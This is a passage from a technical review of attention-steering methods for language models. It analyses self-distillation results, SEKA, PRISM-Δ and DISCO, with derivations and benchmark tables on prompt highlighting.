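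| Answer tokens only | 22.0 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 49.0 | 38.7 |

The largest difference is on MBPP, where the whole-text version does worse than the original model's 17.0%. Plain self-training reaches 29.0%, so the projection is harmful with either loss, though choosing the right tokens limits the harm. Results are more favourable for mathematics. On GSM8K, directions from the final number give 22.0%, while directions from the whole text give 13.0%, less than plain self-training. A poorly chosen subspace can evidently lower the score by several points, so the choice matters even where the best available projection brings no benefit.

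The number of calibration examples has a less orderly effect. Averaged over three seeds, the scores are:

| Calibration examples | GSM8K | SVAMP | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 47.7 | 34.6 |
| 50 (default) | 23.0 | 32.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 |
| 100 | 20.3 | 31.7 | 48.0 | 35.1 |
| 200 | 22.0 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| 500 | 22.3 | 29.7 | 49.3 | 38.5 |

Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that 50 examples are enough, and using ten times as many indeed brings no benefit. But the SVAMP score varies by 6.3 points with no clear trend, which is almost as large as the gap between the top half and the bottom half. With 20 examples, the top half scores 26.0%, only a point above the bottom half in the control experiment.

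The default is also the best setting on three of the four benchmarks, which probably inflates the main results a little. The five settings average 21.9% on GSM8K and 29.6% on SVAMP. On both, that average is a little over 5 points above the result for the rejected half, compared with gaps of 6.5 and 7.8 points with the default.

### Low starting scores and answer format

The starting scores are oddly low. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues measure 11%, 49% and 57% for the three Qwen2.5 models, while the published scores for the same instruction-tuned models are about 50%, 92% and 95%. Sampling error with 100 questions might explain a gap of 5 or even 10 points, but not one of about 40.

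The most likely explanation is that the scorer could not read many correct solutions. The cause could be a strict answer-extraction rule, a length limit that cuts the solution short, or a model that runs on into another problem, as in the example of James's sprints. Instruction-tuned models often run on in this way when a prompt lacks the special markers they saw in training. Another hint is that Qwen3-4B scores 18% on SVAMP, well below its 30% on the harder GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-7B scores 72% on the same SVAMP questions. A difference in arithmetic ability is very unlikely to produce that pattern.

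Answer format can greatly affect measured gains. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 before fine-tuning because it did not reliably end with the required answer line, although spot checks found correct reasoning. Any gain from that baseline would reflect learning the format as well as the skill, so the study used another language model to extract the answers.

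*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) measured the same effect in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 64.29 points under a strict scorer but only 4.62 under a lenient one. SmolLM2, another small model, gained 31.31 and 5.16 points, respectively.

Even a scorer that accepts many formats can give misleading results. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treated the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, so it penalised models that stated their answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a spurious 29.8-point advantage, which disappeared once the scorer used the requested answer line. Such a scorer would similarly penalise a base model that answers correctly and then starts a new problem.

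These experiments used other models and other kinds of training, so they don't measure what share of the gain in Self-Policy Distillation comes from format, but they do show that format could account for all of it. The smallest model's improvement on GSM8K, from 11% to 23%, is entirely within the range that the same model should reach without extra training. The two larger models recover almost none of the missing points, ending at 50% and 58%.

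Results from OPSD, a rival self-distillation method that does not modify the keys and values, also fit this reading. OPSD takes the smallest model to 34.7% on SVAMP, slightly above Self-Policy Distillation, and to 20.0% on GSM8K, but on MBPP the model scores only 2.7%, compared with 17.0% before training. Changes in how the model presents its answers explain such large swings in both directions more easily than changes in what it knows.

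The control experiments don't rule out format as an explanation, even though every version of the model faces the same scorer, because different subspaces can lead the model to lay out its text differently. The loss for mathematics counts only the final number, so the top half could easily contain the directions that make a model commit to an answer and stop. Training on such text would then teach the student to do the same. An easy check would be to rescore the existing outputs, including those of the original model and every control, by taking the answer to the original question and ignoring whatever follows. If the top half kept its lead, the case that the gradient-derived directions have something to do with mathematics would be much stronger.

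Until then, the modest reading is that the projection can produce cleaner training text with almost no extra compute, which may still be useful. But one could also train on unhooked completions cut off after their first answer, and a fair test of the hook as a cleaning tool should include this baseline.

### Directions taken from another domain

Hao and colleagues call their method capability-selective, meaning that the calibration set determines which skill the directions target. They also report that the benefits carry over to other skills. In one experiment, they compute the directions for Qwen2.5-0.5B from multiple-choice questions, train on the resulting answers, and then test the model on mathematics and programming.

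| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | SVAMP | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0 | 32.7 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| SSD on multiple choice | 48.0 | 36.0 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Self-Policy Distillation on multiple choice | 49.0 | 38.7 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 21.0 |

The 15-point rise on GSM8K is larger than the method's 11-point gain in the corresponding run with directions and training text from GSM8K itself. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a reasoning signal that transfers between domains. If so, it is strange that SVAMP gains only one question. SSD, which has no projection, also gains 8 points on GSM8K from multiple-choice text, so a good part of the rise doesn't depend on the subspace. The result is also hard to reconcile with selectivity, because directions chosen for answering multiple-choice questions appear to work at least as well on GSM8K as those chosen for GSM8K itself.

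The experiment changes both the training prompts and the subspace, so it is hard to tell which is responsible for the result. A cleaner test would keep the mathematics prompts and use directions from another domain. Hao and colleagues give one such example, without fine-tuning, and present it as a failure.

In the problem, two trains leave San Rafael together, travel 80 miles west, and travel 150 miles north the next day. The question is how far each train travels in the two days. The original Qwen model adds 80 and 150 and correctly answers 230 miles for each. Hao and colleagues then switch on a hook whose directions come from 20 programming examples. The model now doubles 80 to get 160 miles for the first train, assigns the 150 miles to the second, and adds the two to answer 310.

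The model treats the two stages of one journey as the journeys of two different trains. Its sums are correct and it ends with a clear answer, so the error is in how it connects the distances to the trains. Hao and colleagues suggest that the projection deleted information needed for mathematics but not for programming. That is plausible given what the hook edits. To work out what "each" refers to, the model has to use attention to retrieve the right details from earlier in the problem, and deleting half of the directions in two layers could well disturb this.

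It is less certain that the programming examples caused the error. In the problem about James's sprints, the directions came from mathematics, and the hooked model still missed a detail, counting three sprints a week instead of three on each of three days. Removing half of every key and value might alone explain both errors. Separating the two explanations would require running the same set of mathematics problems with each subspace and counting how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

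## Subspaces from contrasting prompts

Comparing prompts can also produce directions, without a loss or a backward pass. SEKA and PRISM-Δ, two linked methods from March 2026, run the same sentence through a model after different questions, record how the keys change, and use the results to choose directions along which to amplify keys. Both methods are designed for prompt highlighting, in which a user marks part of a prompt, such as a new fact or an instruction, and the steering is meant to make the model give it more weight.

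### PASTA and its cost

In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) designed PASTA to make models respond to emphasis as readers respond to bold type. PASTA edits the attention weights after the softmax. It multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. A marked sentence that had 5% of a token's attention ends up with 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or 84%. This is the same as adding ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the score of every marked token, whatever the query. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) replace a fixed boost like this with one that dynamically adjusts the marked text's share of attention.

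Applying PASTA to every head of LLaMA-7B made the model worse at writing JSON than it was without steering. Zhang and colleagues then tested each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, kept the heads that did well on all of them, and recommended steering 50 to 150. This raised the model's average score on four tasks from 67.3% to 95.5%, or to 85.9% when the head search left out the task being tested. Too much emphasis could still make a model neglect other parts of the task. With PASTA, another model, GPT-J, wrote valid JSON 91.5% of the time but filled in the right occupation only 18.6% of the time.

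PASTA is also slow on current systems. Most of them use FlashAttention, which splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the processor's fastest memory, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains. FlashAttention processes these block by block and never stores the full matrix of attention weights. PASTA needs that matrix, so the model has to use slower code. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling stored values instead.

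SEKA edits the keys before attention starts, so unlike PASTA, it doesn't need to store the full attention matrix. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the time and memory both methods use on Qwen3-8B with prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. At that length, a single head's matrix has 19 million entries. PASTA raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds, and the peak memory for a batch of ten from 27.6 to 50.8 GB. SEKA added 0.03 seconds and 0.03 GB.

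### Four benchmarks

Li and colleagues took three tests from PASTA and added one with long prompts. Ge and colleagues use the same four for PRISM-Δ.

- **CounterFact.** The prompt gives an old fact and then a new one that contradicts it, for example that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball and now plays baseball. The mark covers the new fact. Efficacy is the percentage of prompts for which the model gives the first token of the new answer a higher probability than that of the old one. A paraphrase score repeats the test with reworded questions.
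- **BiasBios.** The model reads a short biography and picks the person's occupation from 28 options. The mark covers the first sentence, which normally states the occupation, while later sentences may mislead.
- **Pronoun Change.** The model has to rewrite a biography with "they" in place of "he" and "she", and the mark covers this instruction. PASTA's original metric rewarded empty answers, so Li and colleagues multiply the share of pronouns changed by the share of other words preserved.
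- **Lost in the middle.** One of 30 passages contains the answer to a question. Models often miss it when it is far from both ends, so the mark covers most of the middle passages.

### How SEKA finds and uses its directions

SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification) adapts the method from *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which projects activations towards directions that covary strongly with examples of a wanted behaviour, such as truthful answers, and weakly with examples of its opposite. Li and colleagues apply the idea to the keys of single tokens.

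GPT-4o wrote the data, which are pairs of unrelated sentences with a question about each. In one pair, the first sentence says that a portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds, and the second is about a climate model. The model to be steered reads the first sentence three times: alone, after the question about the portfolio manager, and after the question about the climate model. Each time, SEKA records the keys of "capital", the answer to the portfolio question. The question has to come before the sentence because a token's keys can't be affected by later tokens.

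For each key-value head, let the rows of H, H⁺ and H⁻ be the n keys recorded with no question, a relevant question and an irrelevant one. SEKA forms two cross-covariance matrices,

Ω⁺ = HᵀH⁺/n and Ω⁻ = HᵀH⁻/n,

and takes the SVD of each. P⁺ projects onto the leading left singular vectors of Ω⁺, enough of them to cover a share γ of the sum of the singular values (not of their squares). P⁻ projects onto the trailing left singular vectors of Ω⁻, which Li and colleagues regard as least associated with relevance. Every marked token then gets the key

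k′ = k + (g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k)/2.

The left singular vectors describe keys recorded without a question. This matches the benchmarks, where the question comes after the marked text and so can't influence its keys. The tuned value of g⁻ was zero in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so P⁻ has no effect in those cases.

The edit adds q · (g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k)/(2√d) to the attention score. Over all queries and keys, these additions form a matrix whose rank is at most the number of directions kept. Its columns for unmarked tokens are zero. The added term depends on the query, unlike PASTA's boost. For example, if keys have two entries and the subspace covers only the second, then with g⁺ = 2 and g⁻ = 0 the key (1, 2) becomes (1, 4). Its product with the query (1, 1) rises from 3 to 5, but its product with (1, −1) falls from −1 to −3, so the second query attends less to the marked token.

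SEKA's edit also differs from projecting a fixed steering vector because it moves each token's key in a direction that depends on that key. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the gain on a projected fixed vector moves activations along only one line, however many dimensions the subspace has.

SEKA edits only the heads whose keys for the answers change enough between the relevant and the irrelevant question. It measures this change as the average distance D between the two versions of a key and compares it with a threshold δ, which must also be tuned. In the speed test, SEKA edited 175 of the 288 key-value heads.

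D may measure more than relevance. The question about the portfolio manager repeats nearly every word of the sentence except the answer, while the other question shares almost nothing with it, so a head that detects repeated text would also show a large D. A question that repeated the words without asking about "capital" would separate relevance from repetition. The questions also differ in length, which changes the sentence's position. If the keys are recorded after RoPE, that shift alone rotates them and adds to D, and neither Li and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues specify the stage. The stage also matters for the edit because Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the model families in these experiments, normalise the length of each key before attention. A hook placed before that step would lose much of the amplification.

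### What SEKA's learned directions add

The next table gives efficacy for CounterFact, accuracy for BiasBios and the combined score for Pronoun Change, all in percent. The random-directions column comes from an ablation that edits the same selected heads but uses random subspaces instead of the learned ones.

| Benchmark | Model | Unsteered | PASTA | Random directions | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
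| CounterFact | Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 96.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 63.1 | 98.9 | 92.5 |
| BiasBios | Qwen3-4B | 79.8 | 89.6 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 85.2 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
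| | Gemma3-4B | 89.9 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Pronoun Change | Qwen3-4B | 93.1 | 95.8 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 98.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 98.4 | 91.0 | 96.3 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 41.3 | 67.4 | 53.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 93.9 | 68.5 | 47.3 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

SEKA's gains on CounterFact are large, but random directions produce 79% to 95% of the improvement on four of the models and a third of it on Gemma3-12B. Random directions can help because a random subspace with half the directions contains, on average, half of the product q · k, so amplifying it strengthens whatever score the token already had. The learned directions matter more on the other two benchmarks, where random ones sometimes make results worse.

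SEKA's own subspaces may not be very selective either. The tuned values of γ run from 0.70 to 0.998. If a head had 128 singular values, each 5% smaller than the one before, a γ of 0.87 would keep 40 directions and a γ of 0.998 would keep 111. With 111 directions kept, the edit would be close to multiplying the whole key by a constant, so lengthening the marked keys would be an informative baseline.

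CounterFact is also an unusually lenient test. Efficacy compares the probabilities of two tokens, so the score doesn't drop if an edit garbles the rest of the text. The best g⁺ is between 1.0 and 2.4 on CounterFact, but at most 0.4 on Pronoun Change, where the model has to write a whole biography.

Some of the rival methods did better than the averages suggest. With asterisks around the first sentence and no steering, Qwen3-14B scores 90.9% on BiasBios, slightly above its score with SEKA, but only 45.5% on CounterFact. PASTA's scores depend heavily on the choice of heads. On Pronoun Change, three ways of choosing them gave Qwen3-4B scores of 47.2%, 55.4% and 95.8%, and the table shows the best of the three.

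On the long prompts, marking roughly passages 5 to 25 raised SEKA's scores in the middle above those at the ends, reversing the usual pattern. Marking all 30 passages mostly helped at the beginning or the end, while scores in the middle rose less or fell. PASTA mostly scored below the unsteered model in both cases.

### AdaSEKA: mixing subspaces by query

SEKA needs four settings for each model and task. In the same paper, Li and colleagues describe AdaSEKA, a variant that needs only two because it combines several subspaces automatically. It stores four sets of directions, called experts, one each from the synthetic questions, CounterFact, BiasBios and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Each expert comes from 200 examples.

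For a new prompt, AdaSEKA takes the last token's query q in each head and computes a score for every expert m from its top five directions u and their singular values σ:

cₘ = Σₖ σₘₖ (q · uₘₖ).

Each expert's mixing weight is its score divided by the largest absolute score. For instance, scores of 6, −3, 1.5 and 0 become weights of 1, −0.5, 0.25 and 0. The edit is k′ = k + gPk, where P is the weighted sum of the experts' projection matrices.

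These weights are partly arbitrary because the SVD fixes a singular vector only up to its sign. A routine may return u or −u, which give the same projection matrix but different values of cₘ. Whether an expert amplifies or shrinks part of a key therefore depends partly on which one the routine returns. The tuned gain g can reverse all the signs together, but it can't correct the sign for a single expert or direction. Using the square of q · u would remove the ambiguity, but the weights could then never be negative.

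AdaSEKA works well in spite of this. Its clearest advantage is on Pronoun Change with Gemma3-4B, where it scores 93.8% against SEKA's 81.5%. On CounterFact and BiasBios, though, it has directions from the benchmarks' own training sets, while SEKA's come only from synthetic questions. It is also slower and uses more memory, adding 0.27 seconds per prompt and 15.6 GB for a batch of ten.

### PRISM-Δ: decomposing the difference

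Ge and colleagues object that relevant and irrelevant prompts can share SEKA's leading directions. If a question changes a key only slightly, HᵀH⁺ is close to HᵀH, so its leading singular vectors are mostly the directions in which keys have large components in any prompt.

As an example, take two tokens whose keys without a question are (4, 1) and (4, −1). An irrelevant question leaves them unchanged, and a relevant one doubles the second entry, giving (4, 2) and (4, −2). Ω⁺ is then diagonal with entries 16 and 2, and Ω⁻ with entries 16 and 1. SEKA's top direction is the first entry, which accounts for 89% of the sum of the singular values of Ω⁺ although neither question affects it. PRISM-Δ applies the SVD to the difference instead:

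Ω_Δ = Hᵀ(H⁺ − H⁻)/n = Ω⁺ − Ω⁻.

Here the difference has entries 0 and 1, so the top direction is the second entry, the one that the relevant question changed.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies a similar method to ordinary steering vectors. It compares the spread of activations for one concept with the spread for others, which suppresses shared topic and style. It then projects a fixed steering vector.

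A proposition in the PRISM-Δ paper correctly states two properties of Ω_Δ. First, its top k singular directions capture at least as much of its squared size as any other k directions, which is true of any matrix. Second, a direction u contributes nothing to Ω_Δ if Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ agree exactly along it, meaning (Ω⁺)ᵀu = (Ω⁻)ᵀu. But queries don't appear in Ω_Δ, so the proposition can't establish that amplifying the matrix's directions attracts attention, let alone that it improves answers.

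Exact agreement is also rare in a finite sample. If chance lowered the first entry of Ω⁻ in the example from 16 to 14.5, the leftover 1.5 would outrank the real effect of 1.

Using the left singular vectors causes a subtler problem. Suppose the keys after a relevant question all differ from those after an irrelevant one by the same vector s. Then Ω_Δ = h̄sᵀ, where h̄ is the average key without a question. PRISM-Δ would amplify the left singular vector, which points along h̄, and all the prompts share h̄. Adding s, the direction in which the question moves the keys, would make more sense. Li and colleagues observed fairly consistent shifts of this kind in some heads of Qwen3-1.7B.

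Measurements on Qwen3-4B suggest that the top directions of Ω_Δ do not usually follow the average key. Across heads, the top directions of Ω⁺ have an average cosine similarity of 0.254, whereas those of Ω_Δ have 0.068, about the same as random vectors (0.071). If the top directions of Ω_Δ mostly followed the average key, the values for Ω⁺ and Ω_Δ should be closer.

Like the gradient-derived subspace, this subspace has no sign. If the relevant question in the example halved the second entry instead of doubling it, PRISM-Δ would find the same direction, but amplifying it would move the key away from its relevant version. This may be why some of the best gains are negative. For Gemma3-12B on Pronoun Change, the tuned gains were −0.50 for SEKA and −0.30 for PRISM-Δ. Ge and colleagues choose the sign using validation data for each model and task.

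### Head weights that barely differ

Where SEKA switches heads on or off, PRISM-Δ gives each head a weight computed from its average key shift D:

w = log(1 + exp(D − δ)), with the edit k′ = k + g_K w Pk.

This function, called softplus, gives weak and strong heads similar weights at the values of D in Qwen3, though it is meant to let weak heads contribute a little and strong heads a lot. The mean D in Qwen3-4B is 0.137, and on BiasBios δ is 0.08, so an average head gets a weight of 0.72. A head with no shift gets 0.65, and a head with a shift of 0.3, more than twice the average, gets 0.81. These small differences in weight also explain most of the robustness to δ that Ge and colleagues report. When δ rises from 0.06 to 0.20, the weight of an average head falls by only about a tenth, and accuracy varies by 0.6 points. SEKA loses 3.1 points when its threshold drops from 0.12 to 0.06, because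 many more heads switch on at full strength.

An ablation on BiasBios separates the two changes:

| Directions | Head weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ω_Δ | Softplus | 92.38 | 89.62 |
| From Ω⁺ | Softplus | 91.52 | 88.90 |
| From Ω_Δ | 1 for every head | 91.42 | 88.22 |
| From Ω⁺ | 1 for every head | 91.44 | 88.50 |
| SEKA | On or off | 90.92 | 88.74 |
| Unsteered | None | 79.80 | 76.22 |

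On Qwen3-4B, amplifying the leading directions of Ω⁺ equally in every head brings 11.6 of the 12.6 points. This weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that selecting heads is essential. Their test without selection used random directions and cut Qwen3-4B's score on Pronoun Change from 90.4% to 42.0%. Learned directions at a modest gain evidently do much less damage, at least on BiasBios.

PRISM-Δ's two changes do little separately. Softplus weights alone add 0.1 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.4 on Qwen3-8B, while the new directions alone make no difference on Qwen3-4B and lower the score by 0.3 points on Qwen3-8B. Together the changes add about one point, though part of that improvement may come from weaker steering. With a gain of 0.40, the softplus weights reduce the effective gain to about 0.29, and setting every weight to 1 raises it back to 0.40, an increase of more than a third. Unless Ge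 and colleagues retuned the gain for the versions with equal weights, those versions steered too strongly by comparison.

### Results for PRISM-Δ

The next table compares SEKA with PRISM-Δ and with PRISM-ΔV, which edits values as well.

| Model | CounterFact: SEKA / Δ / ΔV | BiasBios: SEKA / Δ / ΔV | Pronoun Change: SEKA / Δ / ΔV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.02 / 99.14 / 98.08 | 90.92 / 92.38 / 92.36 | 95.18 / 96.18 / 96.06 |
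| Qwen3-8B | 99.08 / 99.24 / 98.46 | 88.74 / 89.62 / 89.12 | 98.56 / 99.40 / 99.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.92 / 99.00 / 98.98 | 90.28 / 91.68 / 91.20 | 98.66 / 99.66 / 99.66 |
| Gemma3-4B | 98.04 / 98.10 / 97.68 | 92.42 / 92.90 / 91.64 | 81.53 / 89.08 / 90.16 |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.86 / 98.86 / 93.40 | 93.04 / 92.22 / 91.94 | 97.70 / 97.94 / 94.54 |

PRISM-Δ matches or beats SEKA in 14 of the 15 cells, though its lead is usually a point or less. It also beats SEKA in all nine comparisons on three instruction-tuned models. On the long prompts, PRISM-Δ raises Qwen3-4B's average score from 45.5% to 51.4%, while SEKA raises it to 49.1%. SEKA scores higher than PRISM-Δ on the same prompts with Gemma3-12B.

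The best evidence of a real difference between PRISM-Δ and SEKA comes from Qwen3-4B on BiasBios. Of 5,000 biographies, PRISM-Δ gets 154 right that SEKA gets wrong, and the reverse happens for 81, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. One of the 154 describes an adjunct assistant professor in psychiatry, whom the model labels a psychologist when steered with SEKA.

The BiasBios results for the other four models are less certain. The SEKA scores in the PRISM-Δ paper match those of Li and colleagues to the second decimal, but Li and colleagues describe testing on the second 5,000 biographies, while Ge and colleagues describe testing on the first. The gaps range from −0.8 to 1.4 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.6 points if the scores do come from different biographies.

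PRISM-Δ is slower than SEKA. It lengthened a run on Qwen3-8B from 1.18 to 1.48 seconds, while SEKA added 0.01 seconds. The product g_K wP is a fixed matrix that one could compute in advance, so much of PRISM-Δ's added time is probably avoidable.

PRISM-Δ improves on SEKA more in fluency than in accuracy. Ge and colleagues measure fluency by the variety of two- and three-word sequences in the output, so repetitive text scores low. On BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, the unsteered model scores 4.64, SEKA 3.68 and PRISM-Δ 4.13, so PRISM-Δ loses about half as much as SEKA. Across five combinations of model and task, its loss is 46% to 63% of SEKA's. But PRISM-Δ also scales keys by less. In the BiasBios example, SEKA multiplies the part of the key inside P⁺ by 1.5, while PRISM-Δ multiplies its chosen part by about 1.3, although in more heads. The ablation covers only accuracy, so better directions, a smaller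 edit or both could explain the gain in fluency.

### Editing values as well

Ge and colleagues argue that editing keys only makes the model attend to the marked tokens and doesn't strengthen the content those tokens pass on. PRISM-ΔV therefore repeats the whole procedure on values and adds g_V w_V P_V v to the value of each marked token. The shifts in values are about as large as those in keys but peak in later layers.

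Editing values alone has a modest effect. It raises Qwen3-4B's accuracy on BiasBios from 79.8% to 82.4%, while editing keys alone raises it to 92.4%. On Pronoun Change, Gemma3-4B goes from 41.3% to 52.4% with edited values and to 89.1% with edited keys.

Adding value edits to key edits usually makes the results slightly worse. On CounterFact, all five models lose efficacy. In four of them the key settings stay the same, so the value edits must cause the loss. Qwen3-4B loses 1.06 points, or 53 prompts in 5,000, with a value gain of only 0.02. The largest improvement in the table is 1.08 points, for Gemma3-4B on Pronoun Change, which has just 500 test prompts. On the long prompts, value edits add 0.9 points for Gemma3-4B and 1.1 for Gemma3-12B, but all three Qwen3 models lose between 0.6 and 0.9.

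The biggest failure is Gemma3-12B on CounterFact, where efficacy falls from 98.86% to 93.40% and the paraphrase score from 99.30% to 91.86%. Ge and colleagues have no explanation for it. The value gain is 0.50, the highest in any experiment, but the key gain is also higher, at 3.00 instead of 1.10. Either could be the cause, and a run with a key gain of 3.00 and no value edit would help show which. Gemma3-12B also drops 3.4 points on Pronoun Change, where the key gain moved from −0.30 to 0.05.

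The main reason to edit values as well as keys is text quality, but the two measures of quality give conflicting results. Editing both keys and values scored slightly worse on variety than editing keys alone in all five settings tested. But Claude Opus 4.6, used as a judge, rated the coherence of Qwen3-4B's BiasBios outputs 4.05 out of 5 with both edits and 3.78 with key edits alone, compared with 4.28 without steering. The judge's ratings correlated well with human ratings (r = 0.87), though on only 50 samples. Ge and colleagues recommend editing only keys by default.

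The split between routing and content is exact only within one attention layer. An edit that makes a token attend elsewhere also changes its residual stream, and therefore the queries, keys and values in every later layer. Conversely, a steering vector added to the residual stream to change content also redirects attention. *Don't Lose Focus* removes the parts of a steering vector that would pull attention away from the tokens the model normally attends to.

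### What tests with marked spans can establish

In CounterFact and BiasBios, the user's mark shows the model where the answer is. The only other likely answer in CounterFact is the old fact, stated one sentence earlier, so the model can succeed by copying from the marked sentence. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that editing keys controls attention, and that attention to a sentence can change the answer. They are weak evidence about steering towards honesty or away from refusals, because no span of the prompt contains honesty for the user to mark.

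Lost in the middle is a stricter test because the marked text spans about 22 passages, nearly all of them irrelevant. PRISM-Δ still gains 3 to 6 points on it. However, the marking provides some information about where the answer is, since five of the seven answer positions tested are within the marked passages.

There isn't much evidence for a general relevance direction either. When Ge and colleagues used BiasBios directions on CounterFact, the efficacy of Qwen3-4B fell from 99.1% to 94.9%, almost exactly what Li and colleagues obtained with random directions. When they used CounterFact directions on BiasBios, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.4%, compared with 86.6% for random directions. The two groups used different gains and heads, so the comparison is rough. The evidence is stronger for Gemma3-4B on BiasBios, where CounterFact directions score 91.1% and random ones 85.6%.

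Real users will often mark the wrong words, or nothing at all. Replacing 20% of the marked tokens with irrelevant ones lowers Qwen3-4B's score on BiasBios by 2.6 points. Ge and colleagues also used search tools to choose the text to mark. BM25, which matches words, found 58% of the correct span and brought accuracy to 86.4%, while the neural model BGE-M3 found 76% and brought it to 90.9%. Highlighting can therefore work without a user, but finding the relevant text is already part of answering the question. A simple baseline would be to repeat that text before the question, which would show how much the steering adds.

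## Adding one vector to queries or values

Where there is no marked span, as with honesty or caution, the steering has to reach every token. The simplest way is to add the same vector at every position. Torop and colleagues found that the effect on an attention head depends on whether the vector is added to the keys, values or queries. Adding it to the keys has no effect, at least in the simplified attention they analysed. Adding it to the values adds the same vector to the head's output, and adding it to the queries changes which tokens the head attends to. Their method, DISCO (Disentangled Communication Steering), therefore adds mean-difference vectors only to the queries (DISCO-Q), the values (DISCO-V) or both (DISCO-QV).

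### Why a constant vector cancels in the keys

The proof needs only the attention formula. Suppose an edit adds αc to every key. The score between query i and token j becomes

qᵢ · (kⱼ + αc) / √d = sᵢⱼ + α qᵢ · c / √d.

The extra term is the same for every j, so it shifts all of this query's scores by the same amount t. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(t), and the factor cancels. Another query gets a different t, but it has its own softmax, so the factor cancels there too.

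Now suppose the edit adds αu to every value. Because the attention weights sum to one,

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ + αu) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ + αu.

The head's output shifts by exactly αu, whatever the text contains and wherever the head attends.

A vector αr in the queries adds α r · kⱼ / √d to the score of token j, and this does depend on j. Dividing one token's weight by another's removes the denominator they share, which leaves

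(new aᵢⱼ) / (new aᵢₗ) = (old aᵢⱼ) / (old aᵢₗ) × exp(α r · (kⱼ − kₗ) / √d).

When r is added to the query, a token gains attention relative to another if its key has a larger component along r. Query steering adds no new content, because the head's output is still a mixture of the values already in the context.

A small example has three tokens with keys (3, 1), (3, −1) and (0, 0), values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), and the query (1, 0). It omits the division by √d.

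| Edit | Scores | Attention weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | (4.9, 4.9) |
| Add (1, 1) to every key | 4, 4, 1 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | (4.9, 4.9) |
| Add (1, 1) to every value | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | (5.9, 5.9) |
| Add (−1, 1) to the query | 1, −1, 0 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | (6.7, 0.9) |
| Add (1, 1) to the third key only | 3, 3, 1 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | (4.7, 4.7) |
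| Keep only the second entry of every key | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (3.3, 3.3) |

The ratio formula gives the same result for the query edit. Before the edit, the third token has 0.05 times the weight of the first. The dot product of (−1, 1) and the difference between their keys, (−3, −1), is 2, so the edit multiplies the ratio by exp(2) ≈ 7.4, which raises it to 0.37.

The last two rows show how other key edits avoid the cancellation. Editing a single key changes only that key's score. A projection changes each key by an amount that depends on that key, so the scores shift by different amounts. SEKA and PRISM-Δ avoid the cancellation for both reasons, because they amplify part of each marked token's key and leave the other keys unchanged. Even a constant vector has an effect if it is added to only some of the keys. For instance, if a hook starts adding it after the model has read the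 prompt, the prompt's cached keys lack the vector.

### What RoPE does to the cancellation

Torop and colleagues leave RoPE out of the proof and say that their arguments extend to it with minor modifications. For keys, this holds if the vector goes in after the rotation. A plain hook on `k_proj` adds it before the rotation, and then the key at position n is R(n)(W_K xₙ + αc). For a query at position m, the extra score is

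α (W_Q xₘ)ᵀ R(n − m) c / √d,

which depends on the distance between the two tokens and so doesn't cancel.

If a pair of entries turns by one radian per token, and both the query and c are (1, 0) in that pair, then with α = 1 and without the √d, the edit adds 1 to the score of the query's own token, 0.54 to that of the previous token and −0.42 to that of the token two back. In the slowest pair, the edit still adds 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, so the cancellation nearly holds there. Adding a constant key vector before RoPE therefore shifts a query's attention toward some distances and away from others, regardless of which tokens are there. Adding the vector before key normalisation, which Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use, also breaks the cancellation, because normalisation rescales each key by a different factor.

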